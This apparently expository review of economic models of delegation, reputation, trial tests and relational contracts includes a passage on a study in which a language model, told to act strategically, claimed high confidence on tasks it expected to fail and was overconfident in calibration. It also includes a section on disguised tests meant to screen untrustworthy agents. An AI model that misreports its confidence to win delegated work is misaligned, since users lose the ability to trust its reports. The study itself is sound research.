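If the biased agent took the biased action less often than this, good behaviour would be too common among biased agents to reassure her. She would then tell him nothing, so he would not benefit from his restraint.

With b = 1 and r = 0.7, the first period carries 1/5 of the total stake and the second carries 4/5. The agent takes the biased action in the first period with total probability 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.5, so the principal tells the truth. If the agent behaves well, the probability that he is biased falls from 0.7 to 0.5, just low enough for the principal to tell the truth again.

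Her expected loss over both periods is 0.72. If she had split the stakes equally, a biased agent would have followed his bias from the start, she could not have told him anything in the first period, and her loss would have been at least 0.91.

### More bias, smaller beginnings

With more than two periods the same indifference condition applies at each step, and the stake grows by the factor 4b² every period. A larger bias makes restraint more costly to the agent, so he will restrain himself only for the sake of a larger future. Because the total is fixed, this means smaller stakes at first and faster growth. Over five periods the shares are as follows:

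| Bias b | Highest probability of biased action at which she tells the truth | Growth factor per period | First period's share | Last period's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 8.5% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 2.2% | 57% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.3% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.001% | 94% |

*Optimal Delegation of Sequential Decisions* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2016), which presents an earlier version of the model, illustrates this with a career. A senior official must delegate a series of decisions to a new subordinate whose aims may differ from the official's. The greater the possible conflict between their aims, the lower the subordinate starts and the faster he rises. The paper suggests that a recruit with a record from another institution probably has a smaller conflict, so compared with a recruit who has no record, he starts higher but may rise more slowly.

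The result is the same whether the principal or the agent sets the stakes. If the agent sets them, both types choose the same path, because any other choice would make the principal think the agent was biased. Both sides would prefer to spread the total stakes over as many periods as possible. But the model includes no penalty for delay, and when the bias is large, spreading the stakes this way means years of trivial tasks followed by a sudden promotion.

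### Why the principal would rather not know

A principal can be better off not knowing at the start whether her agent is biased. In the example, learning his type for free before the first period would raise her expected loss from 0.72 to 0.875.

This is because an agent whom she knows to be biased has no reason to believe her or to restrain himself. With b = 1, her loss per unit of stake is 1 if she tells him the truth and he believes it, and 1.25 if he has to guess, so she would like to promise him the truth. But whenever the right decision is 1, she does better by saying 0, and he ignores her because he knows this. Uncertainty about his type makes her honest and gives him a reason to restrain himself. In the example, it reduces her loss from biased decisions by 0.06 and her loss from decisions made without information by about 0.095.

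An unbiased agent doesn't gain from an early test either. If every biased agent were going to reveal himself in the first period, the principal would expect the biased action with probability 0.7. This is above the limit, so the principal would share no information in that period.

All this depends on the principal having to keep the agent. If she could make the decisions herself, she would, since she already knows what is right. In Hua and Watson's model, she can stop delegating after a betrayal, so exposing an agent protects her from him. Here, an exposed agent keeps making the decisions, but without her information. The case against screening is therefore strongest where a principal cannot dismiss or bypass the agent, as when a manufacturer has only one possible retailer in a region.

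### What the result assumes

When messages don't directly affect payoffs, there is always an equilibrium in which players ignore them. Atakan and colleagues look for an equilibrium that is best for everyone. They also impose a Markov restriction, under which earlier periods matter only through the agent's current reputation and the agent takes the biased action with the same probability after either message. He therefore cannot punish the principal for a lie by refusing to believe her later.

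Some of the two-period results hold without it. A biased agent still betrays her at once if the deferred share is below 4b²/(1 + 4b²), and the total probability of a biased action in the first period still cannot be lower than the value given by the formula above. The best equilibrium also splits the stakes the same way. Only the truth-telling limit changes, because a principal who expects punishment for a lie is less tempted to tell one. With b = 1, the limit in the first period rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and she can tell the truth in both periods if r is at most 0.83 instead of 0.75.

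For more than two periods, Atakan and colleagues conjecture that the pattern survives without the restriction, but they prove it only for the case where the agent sets the stakes and meets a new principal each period. They defend the restriction in the general case by arguing that after a lie both sides would want to return to honest communication, so the agent's threat not to listen is hard to believe.

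The same objection applies to one of their own results. When the bias b is below one half, the growth factor 4b² is less than 1, and the principal's best plan is to start with the largest stake and reduce it. That plan depends on her threat to tell an exposed agent nothing, but when the bias is this small, she could tell him the truth and would prefer to. Atakan and colleagues concede that the threat may not be credible, and consider their results most convincing when the bias is large.

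### When no agent is committed

The unbiased agent in this model never takes a biased action, so a single one proves bias. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies the case where every type is tempted. A seller meets a new buyer each period. If the buyer trusts him, he earns 1 from low effort and 1 minus a cost from high effort. That cost is his type, and it stays the same in every period. It is positive for all sellers, so none would choose high effort in a single sale.

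If buyers knew his cost, a seller with a cost of 0.5 could earn at most 0.5 per period. When they don't, a patient seller can earn more in some equilibria, provided buyers think his cost might be lower than it is. In the equilibria Pei constructs, buyers trust the seller while they slowly learn about him. Even the seller with the lowest cost sometimes chooses low effort, so a lapse damages a reputation without destroying it. Sellers with higher costs exploit a good reputation by choosing low effort, then rebuild it with high effort. Eventually buyers stop learning, after which no seller profits from their uncertainty.

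A principal who faces such an agent should therefore not treat one betrayal as conclusive, but she may not gain much from his good behaviour. Pei shows that in the equilibria that are best for the agent, every type between the lowest and the highest cost ends up mixing good and bad conduct in a fixed proportion. With g = 1 and l = 9, that proportion is nine good periods for each betrayal, so she only breaks even. She does at least this well with the lowest-cost type, and at most this well with the highest-cost type.

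Stakes do not rise in Pei's model, since each buyer either trusts the seller or refuses. The model also allows equilibria in which buyers never trust the seller. So do models with a commitment type when the buyer moves first, because a seller whom nobody trusts cannot show what he would do.

### When the agent has the information

The first chapter of Li's (2022) dissertation, *Incentives, Information, and Dynamic Games*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about learning the agent's type. Here the agent sees the right decision, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The principal caps what he may choose, and a higher cap gives him more discretion. He is either unbiased or prefers a number that is higher than the right one by a known amount. There are two periods of equal importance, and the principal cannot commit in the first to a cap for the second.

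An agent who seems unbiased will get a higher cap in the second period, so a biased agent is tempted to imitate an unbiased one in the first. To do so, he must choose a low number when he wants a high one. A higher first cap makes imitation less attractive because he gives up more by holding back. Li proves that more discretion makes the principal more likely to learn the agent's type. If every decision is equally likely to be the right one and the bias is small enough, the principal does best to learn the type with certainty. She should then set a first cap at least as high as the one she would choose in the second period with the same beliefs.

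If there are even odds that the agent has a bias of 0.2, the best cap in a single period is about 0.86. The principal would set it at 0.8 if she knew he was biased, and would let him choose freely if she knew he was unbiased. When a second period follows, the best first cap under Li's equations is about 0.87, so the second period raises it only very slightly in this case.

The higher cap mainly helps the unbiased agent. When the right decision is 1 and the cap is 0.86, a biased agent chooses 0.86. An unbiased agent has to stop at about 0.83 to show that he is unbiased, although both he and the principal would prefer a higher number. Raising the cap lets him show this with a choice closer to the right one. Atakan and colleagues rule out this kind of signalling by assuming that the unbiased agent always takes the action that looks best at the time.

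The two models differ on learning because different parties hold the information. Li's principal can use what she learns to restrict a biased agent and free an unbiased one. In Atakan and colleagues' model, what the principal learns about a biased agent only makes it impossible for her to advise him. Li also measures authority differently, by varying how much the agent may do within a period while the importance of the periods stays the same. Li uses the model to explain why venture capitalists often take more control of a company as they learn more about its founder. The model does not show that a principal should begin with her most important decisions.

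### The cost of postponing betrayal

Where imitation does help the principal, she pays for it at the end. Atakan and colleagues plot a case with ten periods, b = 1 and r = 0.9, in the equilibrium that is best for her. Their formulas give these figures:

| Period | Share of total stake | Probability of bias, given good behaviour so far | Chance that the first biased action comes now |
|---|---|---|---|
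| 1 to 6 | 0.4% in all | 0.90 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 4.7% | 0.875 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 18.8% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 75.0% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both types behave perfectly for the first six periods, so the principal learns nothing about the agent's type from his record. Those periods account for less than half a percent of the total stakes. A biased agent would prefer the first six stakes to be zero, because he would then give up nothing by behaving well. The tenth and last period carries three quarters of the total, and an agent who has behaved well in all nine earlier periods still has an even chance of being biased when he reaches it.

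Adding periods does not remove this problem, because the last period always accounts for more than 1 − 1/(4b²) of the total stakes, which is 75% for b = 1 and about 94% for b = 2. In the two-period example, the principal's expected loss is 0.72, of which 0.56 comes from biased decisions in the second period. She can't avoid that loss by planning to keep the last stake small, because a biased agent who expected this would take the biased action in the first period.

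## What trials and tests reveal about the agent

A small first task is a better test of an agent's ability than of his motives, because he can't do it well just by choosing to.

### Testing ability with a trial order

Importers who need a new foreign supplier often begin with a small order for a simple product. Suppose that the large order they have in mind requires an investment I, which the buyer cannot recover. It returns B if the supplier is able to fill it and nothing if he isn't, and the buyer puts probability p on his being able. A trial order costs c, reveals his ability and delays the large order by one period. If she would otherwise place the large order at once, the trial is worthwhile when

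(1 − p) × I > c + (1 − d) × p × (B − I).

The left side is the investment she expects to save by not placing large orders with suppliers who can't fill them. The right side is the cost of the trial plus what she loses by earning her profit a period later. With I = 60, B = 100, c = 5 and d = 0.9, she should run the trial if she is less than 86% sure that the supplier can fill a large order.

The buyer could also drop the supplier and look for another. If she expects a payoff of 25 from starting again, a trial is worthwhile only when she is at least 56% sure of the current supplier. That threshold falls to 29% if searching is more expensive and starting again is worth only 15, and to 14% if starting again is worth nothing. When searching costs more, the buyer therefore tests suppliers she would otherwise have rejected.

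The buyer can also choose how closely the trial resembles the real order. A closer match costs more, since she may have to send engineers to help, but it is more likely to give a conclusive result. If an inconclusive trial leaves her where she started, then the more a pass is worth to her, the more thorough a trial she should pay for. A larger investment makes her more inclined to run a trial before committing, but it also makes a pass less valuable, so she chooses a less thorough trial.

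How much a success proves depends on how hard the task was. Suppose able agents succeed at an easy task 99% of the time and other agents 95% of the time. Twenty successes in a row raise the odds that an agent is able by a factor of about 2.3. A single success at a hard task, which able agents manage 80% of the time and others 20%, raises them by a factor of 4. An agent who can pick his own tasks can therefore build a long record that proves very little. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which is about AI agents that delegate tasks to one another, describes reputation systems that replace a single score with a portfolio showing an agent's expertise in each domain. This would stop an agent from using success in one field to win work in another, but the principal would still need to know how hard the tasks were.

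Agents may also work harder during a trial than they will afterwards. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, sets out Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which an agent's output is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. Nobody, including the agent, knows his ability at the start. He works hard early on to seem able, but employers subtract the effort they expect, so they learn his ability anyway. If ability and luck vary equally, the first period's output gets a weight of one half in their estimate, while the tenth period's gets a weight of only one eleventh. As employers become surer of his ability, the agent has less reason to work hard. A principal who doesn't allow for this will expect too much from an agent who did well in his trial.

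Effort in this model doesn't stop employers from learning an agent's ability, whereas imitation can hide his motives completely.

### Letting the agent choose his own discretion

*Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013) shows that a principal can sometimes learn an agent's ability before he has done anything, by offering him a choice between two kinds of discretion. In the model, the agent will later receive a signal about the right decision. His ability is the reliability of that signal, which he already knows. The decision is a number, and the agent's preferred number is higher than the principal's by a known amount b. The principal can't pay him, but she can commit to a rule about which decisions he may take.

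Suppose that the right decision is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An able agent's signal is right 90% of the time, a less able agent's is right 40% of the time, and otherwise the signal is pure noise. After allowing for the noise, an able agent's estimate falls between 0.05 and 0.95, and a less able agent's falls between 0.3 and 0.7. Let b be 0.1. If the principal knew the agent's ability, she would set a cap 2b below his highest possible estimate, so the cap would be 0.75 for the able agent and 0.5 for the less able one. She can't offer both caps and let the agent choose, because the less able agent would also take the higher one.

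The principal can separate the two kinds of agent by offering two options and removing moderate decisions from the more generous one. For example, the first option could allow any decision up to 0.56, and the second any decision up to 0.75 except those between 0.39 and 0.61. The less able agent expects to want a moderate decision, so the second option is no better for him than the first. The able agent expects to want something more extreme, so he prefers the second. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, the principal's expected loss, excluding the part caused by noise in the signal, is about 9% lower with this menu than with the best single cap.

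Kováč and Krähmer prove that the principal should offer every agent the same set of decisions when the difference in ability is small relative to the bias, and a menu when the difference is large enough. In between, a single set is better if the agent is likely enough to be able. Forbidding moderate decisions hurts her whenever an able agent finds that a moderate decision is right. They suggest that the headquarters of a multinational might use such a menu by letting a national manager choose between cutting costs across all local activities and closing some entirely.

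The menu separates able agents from less able ones because they expect to want different decisions. An agent who means to betray the principal is harder to catch this way, since he can pick whatever a trustworthy agent would.

### When the right action looks bad

A principal gets most of her evidence by letting the agent act. *On the Costs and Benefits of Delegation in Organizations* (2001) lists the chance to test agents of unknown ability as a benefit of delegation and the risk of worse decisions as a drawback. A principal who stops delegating also stops learning about the agent, so she may never discover that she was too pessimistic.

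Delegating doesn't guarantee useful evidence, however. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a case in which an agent's wish to look good eliminates everything both sides could have gained. As Wolitzky presents it, motorists decide one after another whether to hire the same mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the motorist wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists can see which repairs he made but not whether they were the right ones.

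Suppose a correct repair is worth 1 to a motorist and a wrong one is worth −2, and motorists initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. A good mechanic who always makes the correct repair replaces half of the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. After eight replacements in a row, the probability that he is bad reaches 72%. Hiring him is worthwhile only if that probability is at most 67%, so he gets no more customers.

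Suppose a good mechanic has correctly replaced seven engines in a row, and the next car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gets 1 now and loses all his future business. If he does a tune-up instead, he gets −2 now but proves he is good, because a bad mechanic would never do one. With d = 0.9, the future business is worth 9 to him, so he does the tune-up.

After seven replacements, the next motorist can work out that even a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever her car needs. He will be right half the time, so she expects to lose 0.5 and doesn't hire him. The mechanic therefore loses his business after seven replacements instead of eight, which gives him the same reason to do an unnecessary tune-up after six. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first car, so nobody ever hires him, even though motorists were 99% sure that he was good.

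With these payoffs, this happens whenever d is above 0.75, because the mechanic has to be patient enough to sacrifice a customer to protect his reputation. Patience makes an agent behave well in the models of imitation, but here it ruins him. Wolitzky's proof also covers a mechanic who makes the wrong repair only some of the time. It assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without this assumption, they may hire him occasionally, but his payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

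Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify two properties that produce the result more generally. Customers must be free to refuse the agent, and every action that would make them want to hire him must have some chance of looking like a sign that he is bad. The paper also allows for mechanics who always make the correct repair, whatever it does to their reputation. In the example, motorists always hire if at least a third of mechanics are of this kind. Wolitzky explains that a small share of them doesn't help unless bad mechanics are far rarer still, because an ordinary good mechanic wants to prove that he isn't bad.

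The same pressure can distort advice when the doubt is about ability. Wolitzky describes financial advisers who want clients to think they are clever. Suppose asset A is a better purchase than asset B 90% of the time, clever advisers always know which is better, and other advisers are right 60% of the time. If all advisers reported honestly, clever ones would recommend A 90% of the time and the others 58% of the time. A client who initially saw a 50% chance that an adviser was clever would raise it to 61% if the adviser recommended A and lower it to 19% if the adviser recommended B. An adviser whose information favours B therefore has a reason to recommend A.

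The mechanic's case is probably too pessimistic for a principal who deals with one agent over a long period. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when every party has long-run objectives. A motorist who never comes back gains nothing from what her repair reveals about the mechanic, while a lasting principal can accept a loss today for information she will use later. But the pressure to look good can still be a serious problem. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell study a principal who chooses between a safe option and an agent. The agent wants her to keep trying him for as long as possible, although only one type of agent can produce anything of value. They find that reputational incentives can be too strong unless both sides coordinate on behaviour that is as inefficient as possible.

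### Experts who avoid being judged

The mechanic tries to produce evidence in his favour because he wants customers, but an agent who is already well regarded may prefer that no evidence appears. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, study an expert, such as a surgeon, who recommends either a risky course or a safe one to a series of clients. Nobody learns anything about his competence when he recommends the safe course, but everyone sees the result when he recommends the risky one. The risky course succeeds only if the circumstances are favourable and the client puts in enough effort.

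Clients work harder for an expert they trust, and this changes what a failure proves. Suppose a competent expert's favourable assessments are correct 90% of the time and a less competent expert's 60%, and that clients begin with even odds on which kind he is. A success raises the probability that he is competent to 0.6, however hard the client worked. The effect of a failure depends on the client's effort:

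| Chance of success if circumstances are favourable | Probability of competence after a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

An expert can blame a half-hearted client for a failure, but when a diligent client fails, the most likely explanation is bad advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova conclude that experts become more cautious as their reputation improves, provided failures are at least as informative as successes. Highly regarded surgeons should then recommend surgery less often and succeed more often when they do. They would also produce less new evidence about themselves.

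This conclusion turned out to need stronger assumptions. In a later version of the paper, *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova change the model so that the expert doesn't know his own ability either, and he does routine work whose pay depends on his reputation. He withholds advice only if he dislikes uncertainty about his future income. The earlier version derived his caution from a value of reputation that curves upwards, but in the new model an expert whose income utility curves upwards never withholds useful advice. Without further restrictions, his caution may not rise steadily with his reputation either, as he may give advice at some levels, withhold it at higher ones and give it again above those. In one example, a success moves him to a level at which he stops advising.

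The main result of the new version is that making effort easier for the client can end advice. The client would work harder, which would make each project more productive but also make a failure more damaging to the expert, so he withholds the needed approval. Reducing a fixed cost of the project has no such effect, because it doesn't change how hard the client works. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that this can happen, not that it usually does. They also find that even rare informative reports about the expert's routine work would eventually reveal his ability. A principal who can watch an agent's ordinary work therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's willingness to take risks.

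### When the agent reports its own confidence

An agent can also influence what the principal learns through what it claims before she decides whether to delegate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do each task herself or pay an AI agent to do it. The agent has higher or lower ability and, separately, is honest or strategic. It learns its chance of success at each task, then reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully. A strategic agent only wants to collect fees, which the user pays whether or not the agent succeeds. The user sees how well the agent does only if she delegates.

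In the version used for the experiment, the agent has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one 20%. The user does best to delegate when the chance of success is at least 60%.

Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports, she would take high confidence to mean that the task was easy and attribute any failure to bad luck, so the failure would not change her opinion of the agent's honesty or ability. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing by failing. Arghal and colleagues prove this result for a two-period game, excluding equilibria in which both sides could do better in the final period.

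Suppose instead that strategic agents always claim high confidence, and that the user starts with even odds on honesty and on ability. After a claim of high confidence, she expects success with probability 0.62, just enough for her to delegate. If the agent succeeds, the probability that it is able rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the probability that it is honest falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.46, because strategic agents claim high confidence more often than honest ones do. If it fails, the probability that it is honest falls to 0.13.

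A strategic agent with a hard task gives up this period's fee if it reports low confidence, but the user then takes it for an honest agent and will trust it next time. In this example, it bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than 85% as much as the next one, because a bluff has an 85% chance of failing. Otherwise it bluffs some of the time. An agent whose reputation can survive a failure always bluffs.

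Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, play the agent. They told it that it was strategic and able, gave it its true chance of success, and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, and collected about 4,000 responses. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts constant bluffing. It underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

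They calculate that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would avoid less than a third of that loss. She could discount its claims by the right amount, but she couldn't tell which were true.

In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge how likely it was to be right. It was overconfident even without the game: its confidence averaged 82%, but its accuracy was 73%. The game doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% within it.

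These results come from one model that was instructed to act strategically, so they don't show that language models would do so unprompted. A mathematical rule stood in for human users. The loss varied with the wording of the prompt, from 68% to 85% across the versions Arghal and colleagues compared. Better calibration would not solve the problem, because the model already had the correct information in the first test.

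### Tests that look like the real task

So far the agent has known which of his actions matter. Suppose now that the principal can set tests that look just like the real task. She gives the agent n tests in a row and hands over the real task only if he cooperates in all of them. He knows this plan but can't remember or count the earlier tests, so at each decision he doesn't know whether he is facing a test or the real task. His payoff from the tests themselves is zero.

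Since every decision looks the same to him, he must cooperate with the same probability q each time. If the real task comes only once, his expected payoff is

qⁿ × [q × z + (1 − q) × x].

The first factor is his chance of passing every test, and the bracket is what he gets from the real task. If he never cooperates, he never reaches the real task. The best q is n × x / ((n + 1) × (x − z)), or 1 if that formula gives more than 1. With z = 1 and x = 20, the results are:

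| Number of tests | Chance that he cooperates at each decision | Chance that he passes every test | Chance that he reaches the real task and betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An untrustworthy agent who could recognise the tests would pass them all and then betray the principal. If he can't recognise them, the tests both screen and discipline him. With five tests, he fails about half the time, and he usually cooperates if he reaches the real task. Once the number of tests, n, reaches x/z − 1, he always cooperates, so screening is unnecessary and the principal never learns that he is untrustworthy.

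For a principal with g = 1 and l = 9 who is 40% sure of the agent, five tests are enough. If he passes them all, the probability that he cooperates in the real task is 0.95, above her threshold of 0.9. After a single test, the probability would be only 0.79.

Starting small can't produce this effect, because the agent can see that the stake is small and knows it isn't the real opportunity. A disguised test has to offer what looks like the full temptation. Mystery shoppers are a fairly close example, because a shop assistant knows that some customers are testing him but not which ones. The disguise also has to be good. If the agent recognised three quarters of the tests, he would cooperate in those, and only the remaining quarter would deter him from defecting at other times. The principal would then need 76 tests instead of 19 to make him cooperate every time.

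The calculation also assumes that the principal notices every betrayal in a test, that a trustworthy agent never fails by accident, and that she can commit to her plan. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. With ten tests, even an untrustworthy agent cooperates 96% of the time, so the principal would still expect to gain by giving him the real task after he failed a test. If he expected her to do that, he would lose nothing by failing and would stop cooperating. With 19 tests, nobody fails, so she would prefer to skip the tests if they were any burden to her, and an agent who expected her to skip them would betray her. With five tests, she would not want to forgive a failure, because an agent who had failed would cooperate only 88% of the time, too rarely for her to gain by giving him the real task.

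## Authority as a promise that must enforce itself

A plan of disguised tests fails if the agent expects the principal to abandon it. A promise of authority has the same weakness, because a superior usually keeps the formal right to decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a subordinate therefore only ever has authority on loan. The subordinate keeps it as long as the superior gains more by respecting it than by taking it back.

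This problem arises even when each side knows the other's type. In most of the models that follow, the only hidden facts concern the current period, such as which projects are available or how difficult a job is. Authority can still change over time, and it doesn't always grow.

### The condition for each side

Suppose a subordinate finds one project each period and asks his superior to approve it. Half the projects earn her 10 and half lose her 4, and she can see which kind it is before she decides. He earns 1 from every project she approves. If she vetoes the losing ones, he stops looking for projects, and she has to rely on her own ideas, which are worth 1 a period. She would therefore like to promise to approve everything, which would earn her an average of 3 a period.

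She is tempted to break the promise whenever he brings her a bad project. A veto saves her 4 today and costs her 2 in every later period. In general, she keeps her promise if

gain from breaking it today ≤ d/(1 − d) × (her payoff per period with the arrangement − her payoff per period without it).

The factor d/(1 − d) is the present value of receiving 1 every period, starting next period. With d = 0.9, it is 9, so the right side is 18, far more than 4. She would keep her promise at any discount factor of at least two thirds.

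If she approved projects without looking at them, each would be worth 3 to her on average, so she would have no reason to veto any. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy point out that what a superior knows affects both the quality of her decisions and how tempted she is to go back on her word. A manager who reads every proposal may find it harder to delegate than one who is too busy to read them.

The subordinate has a condition of his own. Once she has approved a project, he controls the budget, and he could spend it on himself and get x = 5 instead of z = 1. If he would earn n a period without authority, he stays honest when

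x − z ≤ d/(1 − d) × (z − n).

With n = 0, this is the limit from the basic model, x ≤ z/(1 − d). If his job would still pay him 0.4 a period without the authority, the right side is 5.4 and he stays honest, but at 0.6 it falls to 3.6 and he takes the money. The threat of losing authority keeps an agent honest only if he would be noticeably worse off without it.

The superior can solve this with a bonus. She lowers his wage by 0.4 and pays him 0.4 at the end of the period if he has run the project properly, so his total pay is the same as before. If he misused the budget, he would now lose 0.4 today as well as 3.6 in the future, which just offsets his temptation of 4. Her own temptation rises to 4.4, because a veto would also save her the bonus, but that is still well below the 18 that the future is worth to her. Payments therefore let one side's surplus of future value over temptation make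 up for the other side's shortfall. The arrangement can last if the sum of the two temptations (8) is no larger than the total value of the future to both sides (21.6).

### Why money lets the terms stay the same

In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) considered such arrangements when both sides are risk-neutral and can pay each other, and when random events are independent across periods. He proved that if an optimal contract exists, at least one optimal contract is stationary, with the same wage, rules and bonus schedule in every period.

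The proof replaces promises about the future with payments today. Suppose a good result this period earns the agent better terms from next period on, and these are worth 2 to him next period, or 1.8 today if d is 0.9. The principal could instead pay him 1.8 at the end of this period and leave next period's terms alone. He has just as much reason to aim for a good result, and she is no worse off, because the better terms would have cost her at least 1.8. Neither side becomes more likely to walk away, since each was already willing to honour a promise of the same value. Doing this for every possible result leaves a contract that settles each period's incentives within the period, so the terms can stay the same from one period to the next.

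The argument holds only if a unit of money is worth the same to the payer and the recipient. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation* states this as a requirement that payments enter both sides' payoffs linearly. The agent must also have enough cash to pay when the contract requires it. Finally, events in one period must reveal nothing about later periods, which rules out a type that lasts. Watson's *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* accordingly lists a stationary environment without initial private information among the features of the standard framework.

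### Who should choose the action

In Levin's model, an agent privately learns his costs each period and then chooses what to do. Upton (2026), in *Authority in Relational Contracts with Asymmetric Information*, asks what changes if the principal chooses instead. Upton finds that when a contract has to enforce itself, the agent's private information is a reason to give the decision to the principal, who knows less.

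Suppose the decision is how much work the agent will do, on a scale from 0 to 1. More work benefits the principal and costs the agent, and it costs him more on some days than on others. If he has authority, he is tempted to do nothing, especially on low-cost days, when he should do a lot. He is also tempted to claim that his costs are high, and the bonuses that get him to admit to low costs must be paid on those same low-cost days. Solving both problems requires credible promises, and the total that can be credibly promised is limited. When that total is too small for the efficient outcome, the agent does too little work at every level of cost.

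A principal with authority is tempted to demand the maximum, especially on high-cost days, when she should ask for little. The agent must still be rewarded for admitting that costs are low, but that problem now arises on different days from the principal's temptation. On low-cost days the principal is already asking for a lot, so she gains little by breaking her word.

Upton shows that the principal's unused credible promises exactly cover the bonus that keeps the agent honest. In his illustration, work of a is worth a to the principal and costs the agent θ × a²/2, where θ varies evenly between 1.5 and 3. The efficient amount of work is 1/θ, which lies between 0.33 and 0.67, and d is 0.718. If both sides' outside options are negligible, the future of the relationship is worth about 0.58 to them together. The principal therefore can't credibly ask for less than about 0.42, and she asks for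 that amount whenever the efficient amount is lower. On the day when work costs the agent least, she should ask for 0.67. She would gain 0.33 by demanding 1 instead, so 0.25 of the 0.58 remains to back the agent's bonus, which is the amount needed to keep him honest that day. The principal can therefore do as well as if she could see his costs.

If the principal should hold authority when both sides know the agent's costs, she should also hold it when only he knows them, but an agent who should hold authority in the first case shouldn't necessarily hold it in the second. He may still be the better choice if the most the principal could demand is far above the efficient amount, because she is then strongly tempted to demand too much. If the private information is about her benefit instead of his costs, the argument favours giving him authority.

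### When authority is the only reward

Many organisations can't pay a manager for individual decisions, so they reward good decisions by letting him decide more. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) models this use of future authority in place of money. The terms of the manager's authority then have to change over time, even though nobody has a hidden type.

Each period the agent recommends a project and the principal decides whether to go ahead. The agent's favourite project is always available, but the principal's is available only some of the time, and only the agent knows when. When he recommends his own favourite, she can't tell whether hers was available. A project yields a payoff only if both of them work on it.

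Suppose that each side's favourite project pays that side 10 and the other side 6, that a default project pays nothing, and that hers is available half the time. There are four ways to run the relationship, with these average payoffs per period:

| Arrangement | What the agent does | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Chooses her project when it is available, otherwise his own | 8 | 8 |
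| Unrestricted | Always chooses his own project | 6 | 10 |
| Restricted | Chooses her project when it is available, otherwise the default | 5 | 3 |
| Centralised | Nothing: she always chooses the default | 0 | 0 |

She would like the cooperative arrangement to last forever. It could if she saw which projects were available, because she would end the relationship the first time he passed over hers, and at d = 0.9 that is enough to stop him from ever doing so. Since she can't see which projects are available, she has to reward him for choosing her project and penalise him for choosing his own, even when his was the only one available.

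She does this by keeping a score, which is the average payoff per period that she owes him from now on. If the score is u, it becomes (u − 0.6)/0.9 when he chooses her project and (u − 1)/0.9 when he chooses his own. The amount subtracted is his payoff this period, 6 or 10, times 1 − d. Choosing his own project gives him 4 more today but reduces the value of his future payoffs by exactly 4, so he has no reason to hide her project when it is available.

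With these numbers, the conditions Li and colleagues derive imply that she should start the score at about 7.85. It rises to 8.06 if he chooses her project in the first period and falls to 7.61 if he chooses his own. If he chose her project seven times in a row, it would reach about 9.87. The most he can get is 10 a period, and she can provide that only by letting him choose his own project every time from then on. Once the score is above 9.6, she uses a lottery to decide whether he gets this permanent freedom or the score goes back to 9.6. If the score drops below 6, she uses a lottery to decide whether to restrict him permanently or put the score back to 6.

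The cooperative phase therefore ends eventually. In this example, it ends in restriction about five times in eight, and otherwise the agent gains unrestricted authority. The principal's average payoff over the whole relationship is about 7.7, compared with 8 if she could see which projects were available and 6 if she gave the agent unrestricted authority from the start. For other payoffs, particularly when the players are impatient, the cooperative phase may end in permanent centralisation.

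Luck determines which of these permanent arrangements the agent ends up in. He behaves the same way throughout the cooperative phase and never passes over the principal's project. An agent who ends up with no discretion may have had few chances to choose what she wanted. Someone who looked only at the record could easily mistake him for a disloyal agent whom she had found out.

An earlier draft, *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), explains why she doesn't alternate between rewarding and punishing him, as firms do in some models of collusion. Both reward and punishment interrupt the cooperation she values most, so she puts them off as long as possible and then makes them permanent. Her profit therefore falls over time even if the agent does well, because she has used up her best way of rewarding him and can't take the reward back.

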